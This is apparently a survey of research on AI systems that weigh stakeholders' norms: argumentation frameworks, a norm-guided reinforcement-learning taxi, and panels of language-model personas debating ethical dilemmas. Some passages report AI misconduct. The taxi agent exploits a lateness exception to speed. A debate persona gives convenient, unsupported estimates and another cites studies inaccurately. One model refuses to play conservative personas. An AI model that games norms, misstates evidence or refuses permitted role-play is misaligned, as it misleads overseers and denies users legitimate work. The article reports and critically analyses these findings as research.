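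The system first checks each avatar separately. The law's avatar recommends legal compliance, and the manufacturer's recommends collecting data. The household's recommends privacy, because its privacy norm defeats its own reporting norm. Every pair of recommendations conflicts, so the system goes through up to three stages to resolve the dilemma.

Jiminy first combines all the arguments. Legal compliance drops out because it can't counter the attack from data collection, and privacy, the only argument that could defend it, conflicts with it. The remaining options are to collect data and report the threat, or to protect privacy.

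Next, the system combines the stakeholders' norms, so a single argument can use norms from several of them. The manufacturer's norm about registration now triggers the law's norm about the GDPR, producing an argument that neither avatar could have made alone. GDPR compliance and data collection attack each other, so legal compliance is now defended. But this makes the dilemma worse, because there are now three acceptable sets of duties instead of two.

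The system applies its own precedence rules only at this point. If the device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. If the device has found a threat, the law also outranks the household; otherwise, the household outranks the law. In this case the law outranks both others, which leaves one set.

| Stage | Acceptable sets of duties |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare arguments | Collect data and report the threat; *or* protect privacy |
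| 2. Combine norms | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat; *or* collect data and report the threat; *or* comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
| 3. Apply precedence rules | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat |

The speaker follows a data protection regulation while giving up its users' privacy, which seems odd. This happens because the table of conflicts lists privacy as incompatible with obeying the law but compatible with the GDPR. The avatars can't dispute the table, since the system requires them all to share it.

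### Agreement or ruling

Liao and colleagues call it moral agreement when comparing arguments or combining norms leaves only one possible decision. This resembles the result of a debate whose rules everyone accepted beforehand. It isn't convergence, because no avatar changes its norms, and it isn't a compromise, because the avatars have no fallback and no way to measure what they gain.

An agreement reached by combining norms is harder to attribute to the parties. In the speaker example, the manufacturer's own norm about registration supports a GDPR duty that conflicts with the data collection the manufacturer wants. Liao and colleagues suggest that stakeholders in sensitive applications might agree to accept the result of the earliest stage that resolves the dilemma. This could keep a stakeholder's norms from being combined with a rival's judgements.

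The third stage produces a ruling. The household's privacy norm loses because a rule puts the law first, and neither the household nor its avatar has to accept this. The avatars agree more fully when their norms all recommend the same action from the start, such as sounding the alarm when a hospital's sensors detect smoke, but in that case they have no dispute to resolve.

### How one altered norm changes the result

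Suppose someone replaces the law's GDPR norm with a permission, so that a company doing business in Norway does not have to protect its users' privacy. The first stage is unchanged, but in the second, the manufacturer's registration triggers the permission, which defeats both privacy and data collection because the system ranks permissions above duties. Only legal compliance and reporting the threat remain. The speaker no longer has a duty to follow the GDPR, and the dispute ends in an agreement instead of a ruling. Even if the permission was a drafting error, the system would never reach the precedence rules, and the record would show that the stakeholders' norms had settled the dispute.

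Deleting the GDPR norm leads to the same two duties, but only after the precedence rules apply. Neither of the sets left by the second stage then includes legal compliance, so the ruling produces a recommendation that the arguments had already eliminated.

A mistake in the precedence rules can have worse effects. If someone reverses the second rule, so that the household outranks the law when there is a threat, the same procedure selects privacy and GDPR compliance, and the speaker doesn't report a danger to many lives. The same happens under the original rules if the speaker wrongly concludes that there is no threat. Liao and colleagues treat the threat as a plain fact to keep the example short, but note that stakeholders could dispute whether something legally counts as a threat.

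### What written norms offer and what they require

When the speaker gives up privacy, an investigator can trace the reason. The argument for legal compliance attacks the argument for privacy, and the precedence rule about threats prevents the privacy argument from attacking it in turn. The same norms and facts always produce the same acceptable sets. An avatar has no learned tendency to please the others, and its norms don't drift during the negotiation. One can also work out in advance when it will refuse and which rules could override the refusal. An avatar therefore follows its written norms faithfully, but those norms may still fail to express what the stakeholder meant.

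Since the norms cover only situations that someone has foreseen, developers could in principle resolve every dilemma before releasing the device. In an extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues argue against this because stakeholders may change during the device's life, and because running the advisor shows which stakeholders supported each decision.

The method has several limitations. People have to write the norms and the table of conflicts. If a situation doesn't meet the conditions of any norm, the device follows its ordinary program without moral advice. More than one acceptable set may remain even after the third stage, and one option is then to let the device choose freely. The number of sets to check can grow exponentially from stage to stage, so a self-driving car might have to act on whatever result it has when time runs out.

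Someone also has to decide who takes precedence. That decision determines the outcome in the speaker example, yet Liao and colleagues take the precedence rules as given. In their 2019 paper, they expected certification authorities to provide the ranking of values, but listed the choice of ranking as an open problem.

Stakeholders can still act strategically when they write their norms. The 2019 paper notes that a user who has seen everyone else's norms before writing their own may have an unfair advantage. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) adds that a manufacturer may not want to reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with other companies. Stakeholders might therefore put as little as possible into their avatars. The 2023 design includes one safeguard, meant to stop a stakeholder from triggering a precedence rule in its own favour just by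 describing the situation in a way that others dispute.

### Adding a learning agent

Alcaraz also objects that Jiminy approves actions before the device takes them, so it can't learn from their consequences. An action that breaks no norm now may make a violation unavoidable later. Alcaraz's thesis addresses this by combining the avatars with reinforcement learning in a system called π-NoCCHIO.

In this system, the avatars judge the result of an action instead of recommending one, and they argue about whether a norm applies. Suppose a self-driving taxi stops on the road, which a norm forbids. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are exempt, and the law's avatar replies that the exemption doesn't hold when a parking space is nearby. If the norm still applies after the argument, the agent receives a signal that it has committed a violation. It learns to predict the violations and the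 ordinary reward that will follow each action. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward from those with the fewest expected violations. Alcaraz doesn't subtract violations from the reward because a large enough reward could then make a violation worthwhile.

Alcaraz tested the system on a simulated taxi in a 10-by-10 grid, with norms against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the agent earned a reward of 77 out of a possible 79 without violating any norm. It lost two points by stepping back once before picking up its passenger, because it couldn't detect when morning was about to end.

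A second version removed the penalty for waiting before the pickup and added a reward for the pickup. The agent earned the maximum of 140.5, again without violations, by waiting until evening. The norms treated a taxi with a passenger in the evening as late, and lateness excused speeding. This exception applied even if the taxi had made itself late, and the agent learned to exploit it. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and, elsewhere in the thesis, proposes ways to reduce it.

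In another test, Alcaraz let the agent tolerate one expected violation, and the agent took a shortcut across the pavement for a higher reward. These experiments show that an agent can learn to follow the avatars' verdicts in a small simulated world. They are weaker evidence about moral disagreement, because the two stakeholders dispute only a few exceptions to traffic rules.

Developers can remove the avatars after training, which keeps the stakeholders' reasoning private, and reconnect them after an accident to see which norms applied. This would not fully explain the taxi's behaviour, because its choices come from learned predictions. The thesis also presents an algorithm that finds exceptions to known norms in data, so people would have less to write by hand.

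### Arguing from possible outcomes

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses argumentation to choose between plans when moral theories disagree and outcomes are uncertain. Each argument defends a plan from the point of view of one possible outcome. An argument for a second plan attacks the first if some moral theory prefers the second argument's outcome and also expected the second plan to turn out better.

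For example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, the outcome in which the drug would have worked provides an argument against its choice. If it researches the drug and fails, there is no such argument, because the research was still the better choice given what the company knew. For each plan, the planner adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that provide arguments against it, counting an outcome more than once if it provides several, and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

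Kolker and colleagues tested this on a case in which Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla or wait 200 minutes for a new supply. For every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying and Carla has a 10% chance. When the theories concerned with Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally, the planner chose for Hal to steal the insulin, with a total of 0.109. When the theory concerned with Carla's welfare ranked first, it chose for him to wait at home.

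Adding a theory that forbids all stealing, with the same rank as the other two, raised the total to 0.237, but the planner still chose to steal. A prohibition that is absolute within its own theory can therefore be overridden if that theory isn't ranked first. As with Jiminy, stakeholders have to supply the ranking.

The planner took less than a tenth of a second on this problem, which has only 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the amount of computation to grow exponentially and recommend the current method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

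## Panels of language models playing ethical theories

Language models can argue about dilemmas that no written norm covers, so designers don't have to foresee every case. But designers lose the guarantee that the same inputs always lead to the same result. ADEPT, Zohny's system of personas for debating medical dilemmas, is an example of both the benefit and the drawback.

The test case concerns a fictional English health service area that expects 58 adults to need a ventilator within 72 hours but has only 32 machines. The panel has to recommend one of four rules:

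- Dynamic prognosis: give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive in the short term, reassess every 48 hours, and move a machine to someone else if a patient gets much worse.
- Tie-break lottery: rank patients by the same prognosis score and draw lots if there is a tie for the last machine, with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and front-line health staff.
- One-shot allocation: allocate once by prognosis and never withdraw a ventilator to give it to someone else.
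- Essential workers: follow the dynamic rule, but add a point to the scores of essential workers.

Zohny ran two debates, each with six personas played by OpenAI's model o3. The personas made opening statements, replied to one another and voted in a secret ballot. Four personas took part in both debates, and the other two were different each time.

| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
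| Disability-rights advocate | Tie-break lottery | Tie-break lottery |
| Intensive care nurse | Dynamic prognosis | Tie-break lottery |
| Consequentialist | Dynamic prognosis | Tie-break lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Tie-break lottery | One-shot allocation |
| Catholic bioethicist | Tie-break lottery | – |
| Care ethicist | Tie-break lottery | – |
| Legal arbiter | – | Tie-break lottery |
| Deontologist | – | One-shot allocation |

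### One policy, two sets of reasons

On the first panel, most supporters of the tie-break lottery objected to taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. The Catholic bioethicist argued that this would make the first patient's death a means to an end, and the care ethicist argued that it would destroy families' trust. The disability-rights advocate said that disabled patients might lose their ventilators because they recovered slowly. The virtue ethicist liked the lottery as a way of admitting that prognoses can be wrong. On the other side, the consequentialist estimated that dynamic prognosis would save six to nine more people, and the nurse wanted to be able to reuse ventilators that were no longer helping.

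On the second panel, the legal arbiter said that no English authority supports withdrawing treatment solely to reallocate it. The nurse now stressed that patients who were benefiting should keep their machines. The consequentialist decided that lawsuits, lost public trust and staff leaving outweighed the extra survivors. The deontologist rejected the lottery because its extra tickets denied patients equal respect. The virtue ethicist also preferred one-shot allocation, arguing that connecting a patient to a ventilator creates a covenant of care.

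The tie-break lottery won both debates 4–2, partly because personas with different concerns could all accept it. Opponents of withdrawal thought it ruled out withdrawal, although the text of the rule doesn't mention it. The rule also keeps the ranking by prognosis, since the lottery applies only to a tie for the last of the 32 machines. If the four personas that were in both debates had voted the same way each time, the rule would still have won the second debate, with three votes against two for one alternative and one for another.

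The choice of options also limited the result. All four rules start from a prognosis score, so no persona could vote for an equal lottery among all 58 patients. The disability-rights advocate proposed making a lottery the main method, and the nurse proposed a longer treatment trial of five to seven days, but neither was an option in the vote. Fixed options make the panels easier to compare, but they leave the personas nothing to trade, so the result was a majority vote among partly overlapping views, without any bargaining.

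Two debates aren't enough to show that adding a lawyer or a deontologist generally changes the other members' minds. Zohny's abstract reports that four personas who sat on both panels changed their final positions, but the vote tables show three. Each debate had only one ballot, so those three voted differently in separate runs rather than changing their votes during a debate. The model's answers vary between runs, and the nurse might have voted differently if the same panel had met again. Repeating each debate many times would help separate the effect of the new members from this variation.

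The debates show that a model can argue for more than one policy from the same persona instructions, and that a stable majority can hide a change in who supports a policy and why. The consequentialist is the clearest example. In the second debate, it estimated that the lottery would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2%, which is about one person at most if the figure refers to the 58 patients. Its earlier estimate was six to nine, and it gave no data to explain the drop. Zohny calls the reasoning "adaptively convenient" and also found that the care ethicist had cited studies inaccurately. Readers can find such problems in a full transcript, but they can't learn from it what made the model change its estimate.

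### From deadlock to near-unanimity

Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, let the agents change the proposal. Their agents represent people with a stake in the decision (the person who decides, the person most affected and a third party) rather than ethical theories. Before the debate, each agent writes a first-person account of who is deciding, who else is affected, what each action might lead to, what remains uncertain and what the agent itself would do.

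The main test used five cases, including a hospital allocation, a whistleblower at a drug company and an engineer working on self-driving cars. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-4o, debated each case ten times, which makes 100 debates. Cooper and Velásquez compared four designs, each more structured than the one before:

| Design | Full consensus |
|---|---|
| Agents debate for three rounds and choose from a fixed list of actions | 6% |
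| Agents may propose new actions, and a moderator may combine them | 9% |
| Agents see the moderator's synthesis and can accept it, accept it with changes or reject it | 0% |
| The moderator writes the requested changes into one proposal, and agents vote yes or no | 78 of 82 debates (95%) |

When agents could propose new actions, they did so in 73% of their final statements. The moderator, another language model, found a coherent synthesis in 82% of debates, but the agents rarely settled on one by themselves. Once the agents saw the synthesis, none rejected it outright, and at least two of the three agreed in every debate. Still, no debate reached full consensus, because each agent wanted a different change. In the final design, the agents cast 242 of their 246 votes in favour.

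The 95% figure leaves out the 18 debates that produced no synthesis. Counting all 18 as failures would give 78%, though some may have reached agreement without needing a synthesis.

### Compromise or manufactured assent

Cooper and Velásquez interpret the final votes as a sign that agents revise their positions once a proposal meets their objections. Two results lend this some support: the integrated proposals addressed an average of 2.98 of the three requested changes, and the few refusals came from agents with something to lose. The senior colleague refused in three whistleblower debates, and a future pedestrian refused in one self-driving car debate.

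But the last step both improved the proposal and removed the option of accepting with changes, so an agent that still wanted something different had to approve or reject the whole text. Putting the earlier synthesis to a yes-or-no vote, or letting agents request further changes to the integrated proposal, could separate the two effects. If the earlier synthesis also passed almost every time, the form of the ballot would explain most of the agreement.

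The protocol also specifies no fallback, so it is unclear whether an agent that votes yes prefers the proposal to having no agreement. GPT-4o's agents unanimously approved the proposal in all 42 of their debates, while GPT-5.4 nano's agents did so in 36 of 40. GPT-4o's agents may have received better proposals, or they may have been more willing to say yes. Only four debates ended without unanimity, so the difference could also be due to chance. The integrated proposals probably contain some real compromise, but the experiment can't show how much of the rise from 0% to 95% that compromise explains.

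The models' parameters were the same in all four designs, so the protocol must account for most of the increase from 6%. Changing the moderator from GPT-4o mini to Claude Sonnet 4.6 made little difference to GPT-5.4 nano's overall agreement rate, which went from 90% to 88%. Results for individual cases were less stable, and agreement on the self-driving car case fell from nine debates in ten to six.

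Cooper and Velásquez repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 cases from DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday moral problems. Of the 60 debates, 22 reached agreement before the integrated proposal was needed. The other 38 went to a vote, and 35 of those votes were unanimous. Full agreement was therefore reached in 57 of the 60 debates, so the paper's figure of 100% "combined convergence" must also include debates in which only a majority agreed. Everyday dilemmas may be easier to settle, since more than a third of these debates needed no integrated proposal.

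A further test on 30 new cases suggests that the first-person accounts do not cause the agreement. Agents that wrote them reached a unanimous final vote in 52% of 60 debates, compared with 63% for agents told only to think step by step, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates include debates that never reached a vote; the earlier DailyDilemmas result is 58% by the same measure. The accounts also made some votes hard to read. Of 126 votes, 12 contained no clear yes or no, and the analysis counted them as non-rejections even though they outnumbered the five clear rejections.

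Even a true compromise among these agents would not bind the people they represent. Cooper and Velásquez write that convergence under their procedure "is not stakeholder consent".

Concessions are easier to see when agents divide resources than when they approve a text. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), agents with different ethical frameworks debate how to share scarce hospital resources among eight patients. One agent objects that the other's plan deprives patients of nursing care, and the other replies that the first agent's plan denies patients intensive care. Their joint allocation is one that neither would have chosen alone. The paper describes this as a compromise that leaves both better off, though that depends on what would happen if they didn't agree.

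### Reporting disagreement

A panel may be more useful if it doesn't have to agree. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for policy debates that treats a failure to converge as a result to explain to policymakers. The system first builds a list of personas, each with a demographic background and a value system. The personas then make proposals, giving the grounds for each claim and the reasoning that connects the two. An objection must quote the argument it attacks. The system records these moves as a graph and, like Jiminy, uses Dung's theory of argumentation to work out which proposals survive. Finally, it reports how each proposal looks under several value systems, including the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

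The system treats an unanswered objection as conceded, which could still hide disagreement. The persona might accept the point, but the model may also have overlooked it or run out of things to say. Reporting unanswered objections separately from explicit concessions would make acquiescence easier to spot.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe three ways to test KITA AI. The system can debate a new policy, try to reproduce the outcome of a past debate using only web pages from before that debate ended, or debate an altered version of a past case to see whether its proposals change accordingly. They report no results from these tests, so it is unknown whether the system finds the disagreements that matter to the people affected.

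Some evidence suggests that panels can miss such disagreements when one model plays every agent. In *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026), seven agents read a debate about three policies and ranked them separately, each from an assigned perspective such as security or simplicity. When the same small model played every agent, public housing won 23 of 25 debates about a housing crisis. When seven different small models played them, rent control won 15 of 35, public housing 12 and deregulation 3, with 5 ties. Agreement on first choices fell from 46% to 23%, on a scale where a 3–2–2 split scores 14% and unanimity scores 100%. In a case about child welfare, it fell from 71% to 46%, though one option still won nearly every time.

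The single-model panels all used the same Mistral model, so its preferences may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about ADEPT, where o3 played every persona. Zohny acknowledges that both panels may have chosen the tie-break lottery because the underlying model leans towards solutions that seem fair or uncontroversial.

In an earlier version of Sela's system, agents read summaries of all the other agents' critiques and then reconsidered, but this did not solve the problem. They tended to switch to whichever option nobody had criticised, typically one that none of them had supported at first. A moderator's new proposal might attract votes in the same way, because nobody has had a chance to criticise it.

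### Who sits on the panel

In KITA AI, either the user or a language model chooses the personas. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues note that later stages can't recover a perspective left out at this point. In ADEPT, the choice of personas also determines how much weight each view gets, because every persona has one vote. Adding a second duty-based persona would double that side's votes, even if nobody had decided that duty matters twice as much. A moral parliament makes such weights explicit.

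Zohny accepts that the choice of personas frames the debate and suggests that the software could propose new members when an important view is missing. This would help with gaps the software can detect, but a model that leaves a view out of the debate might also miss it when reviewing the panel.

It is also unclear whom a stylised deontologist represents. ADEPT's version follows Kant, and its instructions forbid it to treat consequences as a decisive reason. The consequentialist's instructions do not rule out any action in itself, so new estimates can always change its vote. The consequentialist therefore has much more room to concede from the start. Zohny grants that the personas are neater than real moral thinkers and that the deontologist may be less flexible than a person in the same negotiation.

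In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny proposes peer review of personas to check that they properly represent their views. Ethicists could judge whether the deontologist argues as a Kantian would. They would be less able to judge the disability-rights advocate, because that persona is supposed to represent people as well as a theory, and disabled people disagree with one another. Whether a model keeps to its persona during a debate would have to be measured separately.

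Using personas only to find moral disputes avoids some of these difficulties, because a stylised persona can be good enough to flag a dispute even if it is not good enough to settle it. *OMIT the Action* (2026) studies whether models judge harmful actions differently from harmful failures to act. It uses five personas, including a Kantian and a care ethicist, to find cases where theories conflict, and states that the panel is not meant to define the right moral answers. Each persona answers two versions of a case, one about acting and one about not acting. The benchmark labels a case as a conflict only if one persona answers yes to the first and no to the second, while another does the reverse.

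Making personas more specific brings in influences other than the ethical theory. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a system for group discussions in ethics classes. In pilot sessions, telling a model only to "adopt a deontological perspective" often produced vague answers, so the designers added an age, a gender, a field of study, a writing style and a ranking of values. The agents then expressed their positions more distinctly, but none of the demographic details follows from deontology.

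### Personality and persuasion

Such details can affect who wins a debate. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four language models personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The personas judged 131 relationship conflicts from a Reddit forum, chosen because human judges had disagreed about them. Each persona assigned blame on a five-point scale, from the post's author to the other people involved. Pairs that disagreed then debated for up to five rounds, stopping early if their ratings converged.

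Political ideology and personality had the strongest effects on both the initial judgements and the debates. Libertarian personas reached agreement most often, while authoritarian ones debated longer and agreed less. Personas with low openness or low agreeableness also reached agreement less often, but when they did, the final answer was more likely to be the one they had started with. An agreeable agent's moral view may therefore be less likely to prevail, even if its arguments are just as good. Reversing the order in which the two personas spoke did not significantly change how often they agreed.

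Telling a model to take someone's side in a conflict also changed its judgement. On the five-point scale, where higher scores mean more blame for the other people, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.72 as an outsider, 3.30 when told to imagine being the author and 1.82 when told to imagine being the author's opponent. This suggests that stakeholder agents like those of Cooper and Velásquez may start further apart than agents asked to judge the same case impartially.

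Liu and colleagues note that many of their results match findings from human psychology, but warn that personas can reproduce stereotypes, such as a link between political ideology and moral rigidity. A model may make an authoritarian persona stubborn because people often write about authoritarians that way. If so, a designer who adds a political background to make an agent more realistic may also change how readily it gives in.

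## Whether agents express the values they are given

A panel of personas can represent different moral views only if each persona argues for the view in its instructions. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested this in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* with about 1,200 personas modelled on real people. By the stricter of two measures, more than half failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations, whichever model played them. Few changed much after that, so checking only for changes during a negotiation would miss most of the failures.

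### How the personas got their values and scores

The people were respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and asks about subjects such as religion, work and politics. Atif and colleagues rated each person high, medium or low on two scales, based on their answers to ten questions. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and authority, to secular-rational ones, such as science and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance. Each persona's instructions contained its two ratings, a 100-word biography and a randomly chosen communication style.

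Pairs of personas then discussed topics such as the retirement age or limits on farmers' water use. At every turn, the model filled in a form in which it judged the other persona's values, decided whether to adapt, maintain or defend its stance, considered whether to change its own values in the long term, and wrote a short reply. A summary of each conversation went into the persona's memory for the next one. Personas had about six conversations on average.

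A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each persona's expressed values on five-point versions of both scales. The ratings on the first scale were strongly traditional, leaning traditional, balanced, leaning secular and strongly secular. The judge gave one set of ratings for the first two conversations and another for the whole history. Under the strict reading, a persona with traditional values is faithful only if it is rated strongly traditional or leaning traditional. A rating of "balanced" also counts as faithful under the lenient reading. A persona has drifted if its position over the whole history differs from its position in the first two conversations.

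| Model | Faithful at the start, strict | Faithful at the start, lenient | Drifted, strict | Drifted, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

The low drift figures are limited evidence that the personas' values are stable. The instructions described values to every persona as "deeply ingrained" and slow to change. The overall rating also includes the first two conversations, about a third of an average history, which brings it closer to the rating of those two conversations alone. A persona that already expresses the model's usual values may also have little reason to change.

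The faithfulness figures depend on ratings by Gemini 3 Flash, which often differ from human ratings. Two annotators rated 40 conversations, and their agreement with the model was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was much higher with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35). Atif and colleagues therefore treat the percentages as approximate. Random rating errors would make some faithful personas look unfaithful, but would not by themselves explain why faithfulness varied with what the instructions contained.

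### What made personas less faithful

Telling a persona to be persuasive had the strongest and most consistent effect. It multiplied the odds of being unfaithful by about five with GPT-4o and about three with the other two models. If half of a group of personas were unfaithful, multiplying the odds by five would raise that share to 83%. Atif and colleagues suspect that a model told to persuade aims to make effective and socially acceptable arguments instead of expressing its assigned values. A developer who tells a delegate to bargain hard might therefore get one that argues for a view it wasn't assigned.

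Biographical details also seemed to make models less faithful to their assigned values. When Atif and colleagues removed these details from 82 personas and left only the value positions, strict faithfulness rose to 71% for GPT-4o, 68.3% for Gemini and 39% for Gemma. Part of the rise may come from the choice of personas, since the smaller sample had a different mix of values, and personas with middling values were less likely to be faithful in the main experiment. Even so, designers who add an age or a field of study to make a persona's moral position more distinct may make the model less faithful to that position. ADEPT's personas, which describe an ethical theory in detail, might do better, but this experiment did not test ethical theories.

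### A society with the wrong mix of values

Because the failures had a pattern, they changed the mix of values in the simulated society:

| Values | Assigned | GPT-4o, final | Gemini, final | Gemma, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional and survival | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Balanced on both scales | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

The largest group to move had traditional values and was balanced between survival and self-expression, and many of these personas ended up on the survival side. Since so few drifted between conversations, most of this shift must have been there from the start. Some combinations that were rare in the survey, such as secular and survival values, also became more common.

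Adding more personas would not cancel out these errors as it would random ones, because they are mostly in the same direction. In a vote among Gemini's personas, people with traditional and survival values would have more than three times their proper share. This bias is surprising because earlier studies usually found that language models lean towards Western, liberal values. The topics may partly explain it, since discussions of unemployment benefits or crop prices lend themselves to arguments about economic security. Discussions of religion or family life might have produced a different mix.

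### Agents that leave a position they share

In other experiments, agents' opinions shifted much more. In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026) gave two agents the same strong opinion on a subject such as abortion, gun control or healthcare and let them exchange 20 messages. Neither agent was supposed to argue for the other side, so an unbiased pair should have kept its opinion. The researchers tested nine models on eight topics, with 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and political side. Agents often changed sides, especially when both started out conservative, and the shifts grew as the conversation went on. Standard political questionnaires did not reveal this tendency.

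The design could have amplified the shifts. A separate model classified the opinion in each message, and the software rewrote the agent's instructions to match. A single lapse or classification error would therefore change them. The classifier was fairly accurate, scoring 0.84 out of 1 against human labels, but each conversation contained many messages it could misclassify. This makes the number of shifts hard to interpret, though it does not readily explain why they were concentrated on one side.

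*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) reported a similar result earlier. Republican agents that talked only to other Republicans moved towards the view the model expressed without a persona. In the newer study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided this problem by refusing to play conservative personas at all. Refusal leaves conservatives without a delegate, but it makes that gap visible.

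Agents can also drift by copying the other party. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) found that agents abandoned their roles and mirrored their partners in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. This tended to happen after seven or more turns. Requiring structured responses cut the rate to 9%. Atif and colleagues' personas filled in a form at every turn, which may be another reason they drifted so little. The two results also concern different things, since a person can change their opinion on gun control without changing their basic values.

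### How one agent's values affect the others

An agent that expresses the wrong values may also influence the rest of the group. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) measures this by representing a system of agents as a graph. Each point is one call to a language model, and an arrow from one point to another means the first call's answer becomes part of the second call's input. An agent that speaks in three rounds appears as three points, so the arrows always lead from earlier calls to later ones.

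The experiments covered 56 values, including equality, wealth and respect for tradition, with ten yes-or-no questions for each. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supported the value. Liu, Liu and Shen varied the input to the agent under study by showing it answers from extra agents, which they had prompted to strongly endorse or reject a value. They did not change the studied agent's own instructions or parameters.

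To measure how far a single agent follows its peers, they first fitted the line y = βx + c, where x is the average score of the answers the agent sees and y is the score of its own answer. If β is 0.5, a two-point rise in the peers' average raises the agent's score by one point. Averaged over all 56 values, β was 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B, 0.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B.

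Some values shifted more easily than others. With Qwen3-8B, β averaged 0.42 for universalist values such as equality and social justice, but 0.68 for values related to tradition. If delegates behave this way, one that defends tradition will concede more than one that defends equality, even if their arguments are equally good. But the agents in this test had no moral view to defend, and they were instructed to examine the other answers and then update their own.

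Peers' confidence alone had some effect. In a test of ten values, peers who argued for or against a value moved the agent's score over an average range of 6.1 points. Peers told only to express strong opinions confidently, with no mention of the value, moved it over a range of 1.9 points, so roughly a third of the movement may have come from tone. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that an argument convinced the agent, even without pressure from a majority in a large population.

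Liu, Liu and Shen then changed one agent in a larger system and measured how much of the change reached the final answers. They divided the shift in the final answers by the shift in the altered agent's own answer. The average depended on how the agents were connected:

| Structure | Share of the change that reached the final answers |
|---|---|
| Mesh, with many cross-connections | 21% |
| Chain, in which each agent passes its answer to the next | 16% |
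| Star, built around a central agent | 13% |
| Two designs with fully connected layers | 12% and 11% |
| Tree, with separate branches | 11% |

A change spread further when the altered agent was central or could reach more of the agents that gave final answers. It had less effect when the altered agent also received many answers from unaltered peers, which diluted the change. In a system of fully connected layers, a change to a value with a high β lasted through many rounds, while a change to one with a low β faded almost at once.

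A chain of agents with different jobs can pass on a change in one agent's values almost intact. In another experiment, one agent planned an opinion piece, a second wrote it and a third revised it. Liu, Liu and Shen told only the planner to value detachment from worldly concerns. On a seven-point scale, support for detachment was 7.00 in the plan and the draft, and 6.89 in the final text. Without that instruction, it was 3.00 at all three stages. The later agents' task was to carry out the plan, so they had no reason to correct it. In a negotiation, an agent that drafts the text for others to polish would have similar influence.

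### Representatives that produce the same outcome

These tests measure whether an agent expresses certain values. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a representative by its effect on the group's decision. Suppose that when Ann takes part in a discussion herself, she would rate the outcome 6 out of 10 on average, and Bob would rate it 4. If a perfect representative took Ann's place, their average ratings would still be 6 and 4. The paper measures failure by the largest gap in expected ratings across a range of decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes.

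On this definition, a representative needn't write exactly as Ann does, because her spelling and style may not affect the decision. But a representative that closely matches her individual messages could still fail to represent her, because small differences can build up over several rounds.

Jarrett and colleagues applied the idea to 1,662 discussions of British political questions, with 2,290 participants in groups of three to five. Each participant wrote an opinion, and a language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement, which it revised after the participants criticised it. The representatives replaced participants only in writing the criticisms. Each representative received its participant's opinion on the question, along with that person's opinions and criticisms from other discussions. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters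 on real criticisms, and tested them on people and questions not seen in training.

When models without this fine-tuning replaced one or all of the participants, the predicted ratings of the revised statement matched those of the original significantly less closely. With the fine-tuned models, the match worsened little or not at all. A model given only a person's demographic details did much worse than one given their past opinions and criticisms, and adding demographics to the latter made almost no difference. This fits Atif and colleagues' finding that biographies are a poor guide to values.

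However, the same outcome does not always mean that the representative did its job. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the mediator tended to ignore criticisms that differed from the rest. If it would have ignored Ann's objection, a representative that never raises the objection leads to the same statement as one that does. In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model raised this concern, while the smaller one just agreed with the draft. The definition guards against such omissions by considering several procedures, since another mediator might have taken the objection into account, but the experiment used only one. It also used a model to predict people's ratings, so nobody knows whether the participants would have accepted these representatives.

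*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; final version 2026) shows how far individual and collective accuracy can diverge when language models simulate voters. The study emulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 elections, using data from US national elections and from Aarau, a Swiss town where residents voted on how to spend a public budget. The models received details such as each voter's age, education and political interests. In the US elections, which offered two options, the models' choices matched those of individual voters 84.5% of the time. In Aarau, where voters chose from a long list of projects, they matched 5.7% of the time in the actual vote and 28% in an earlier survey.

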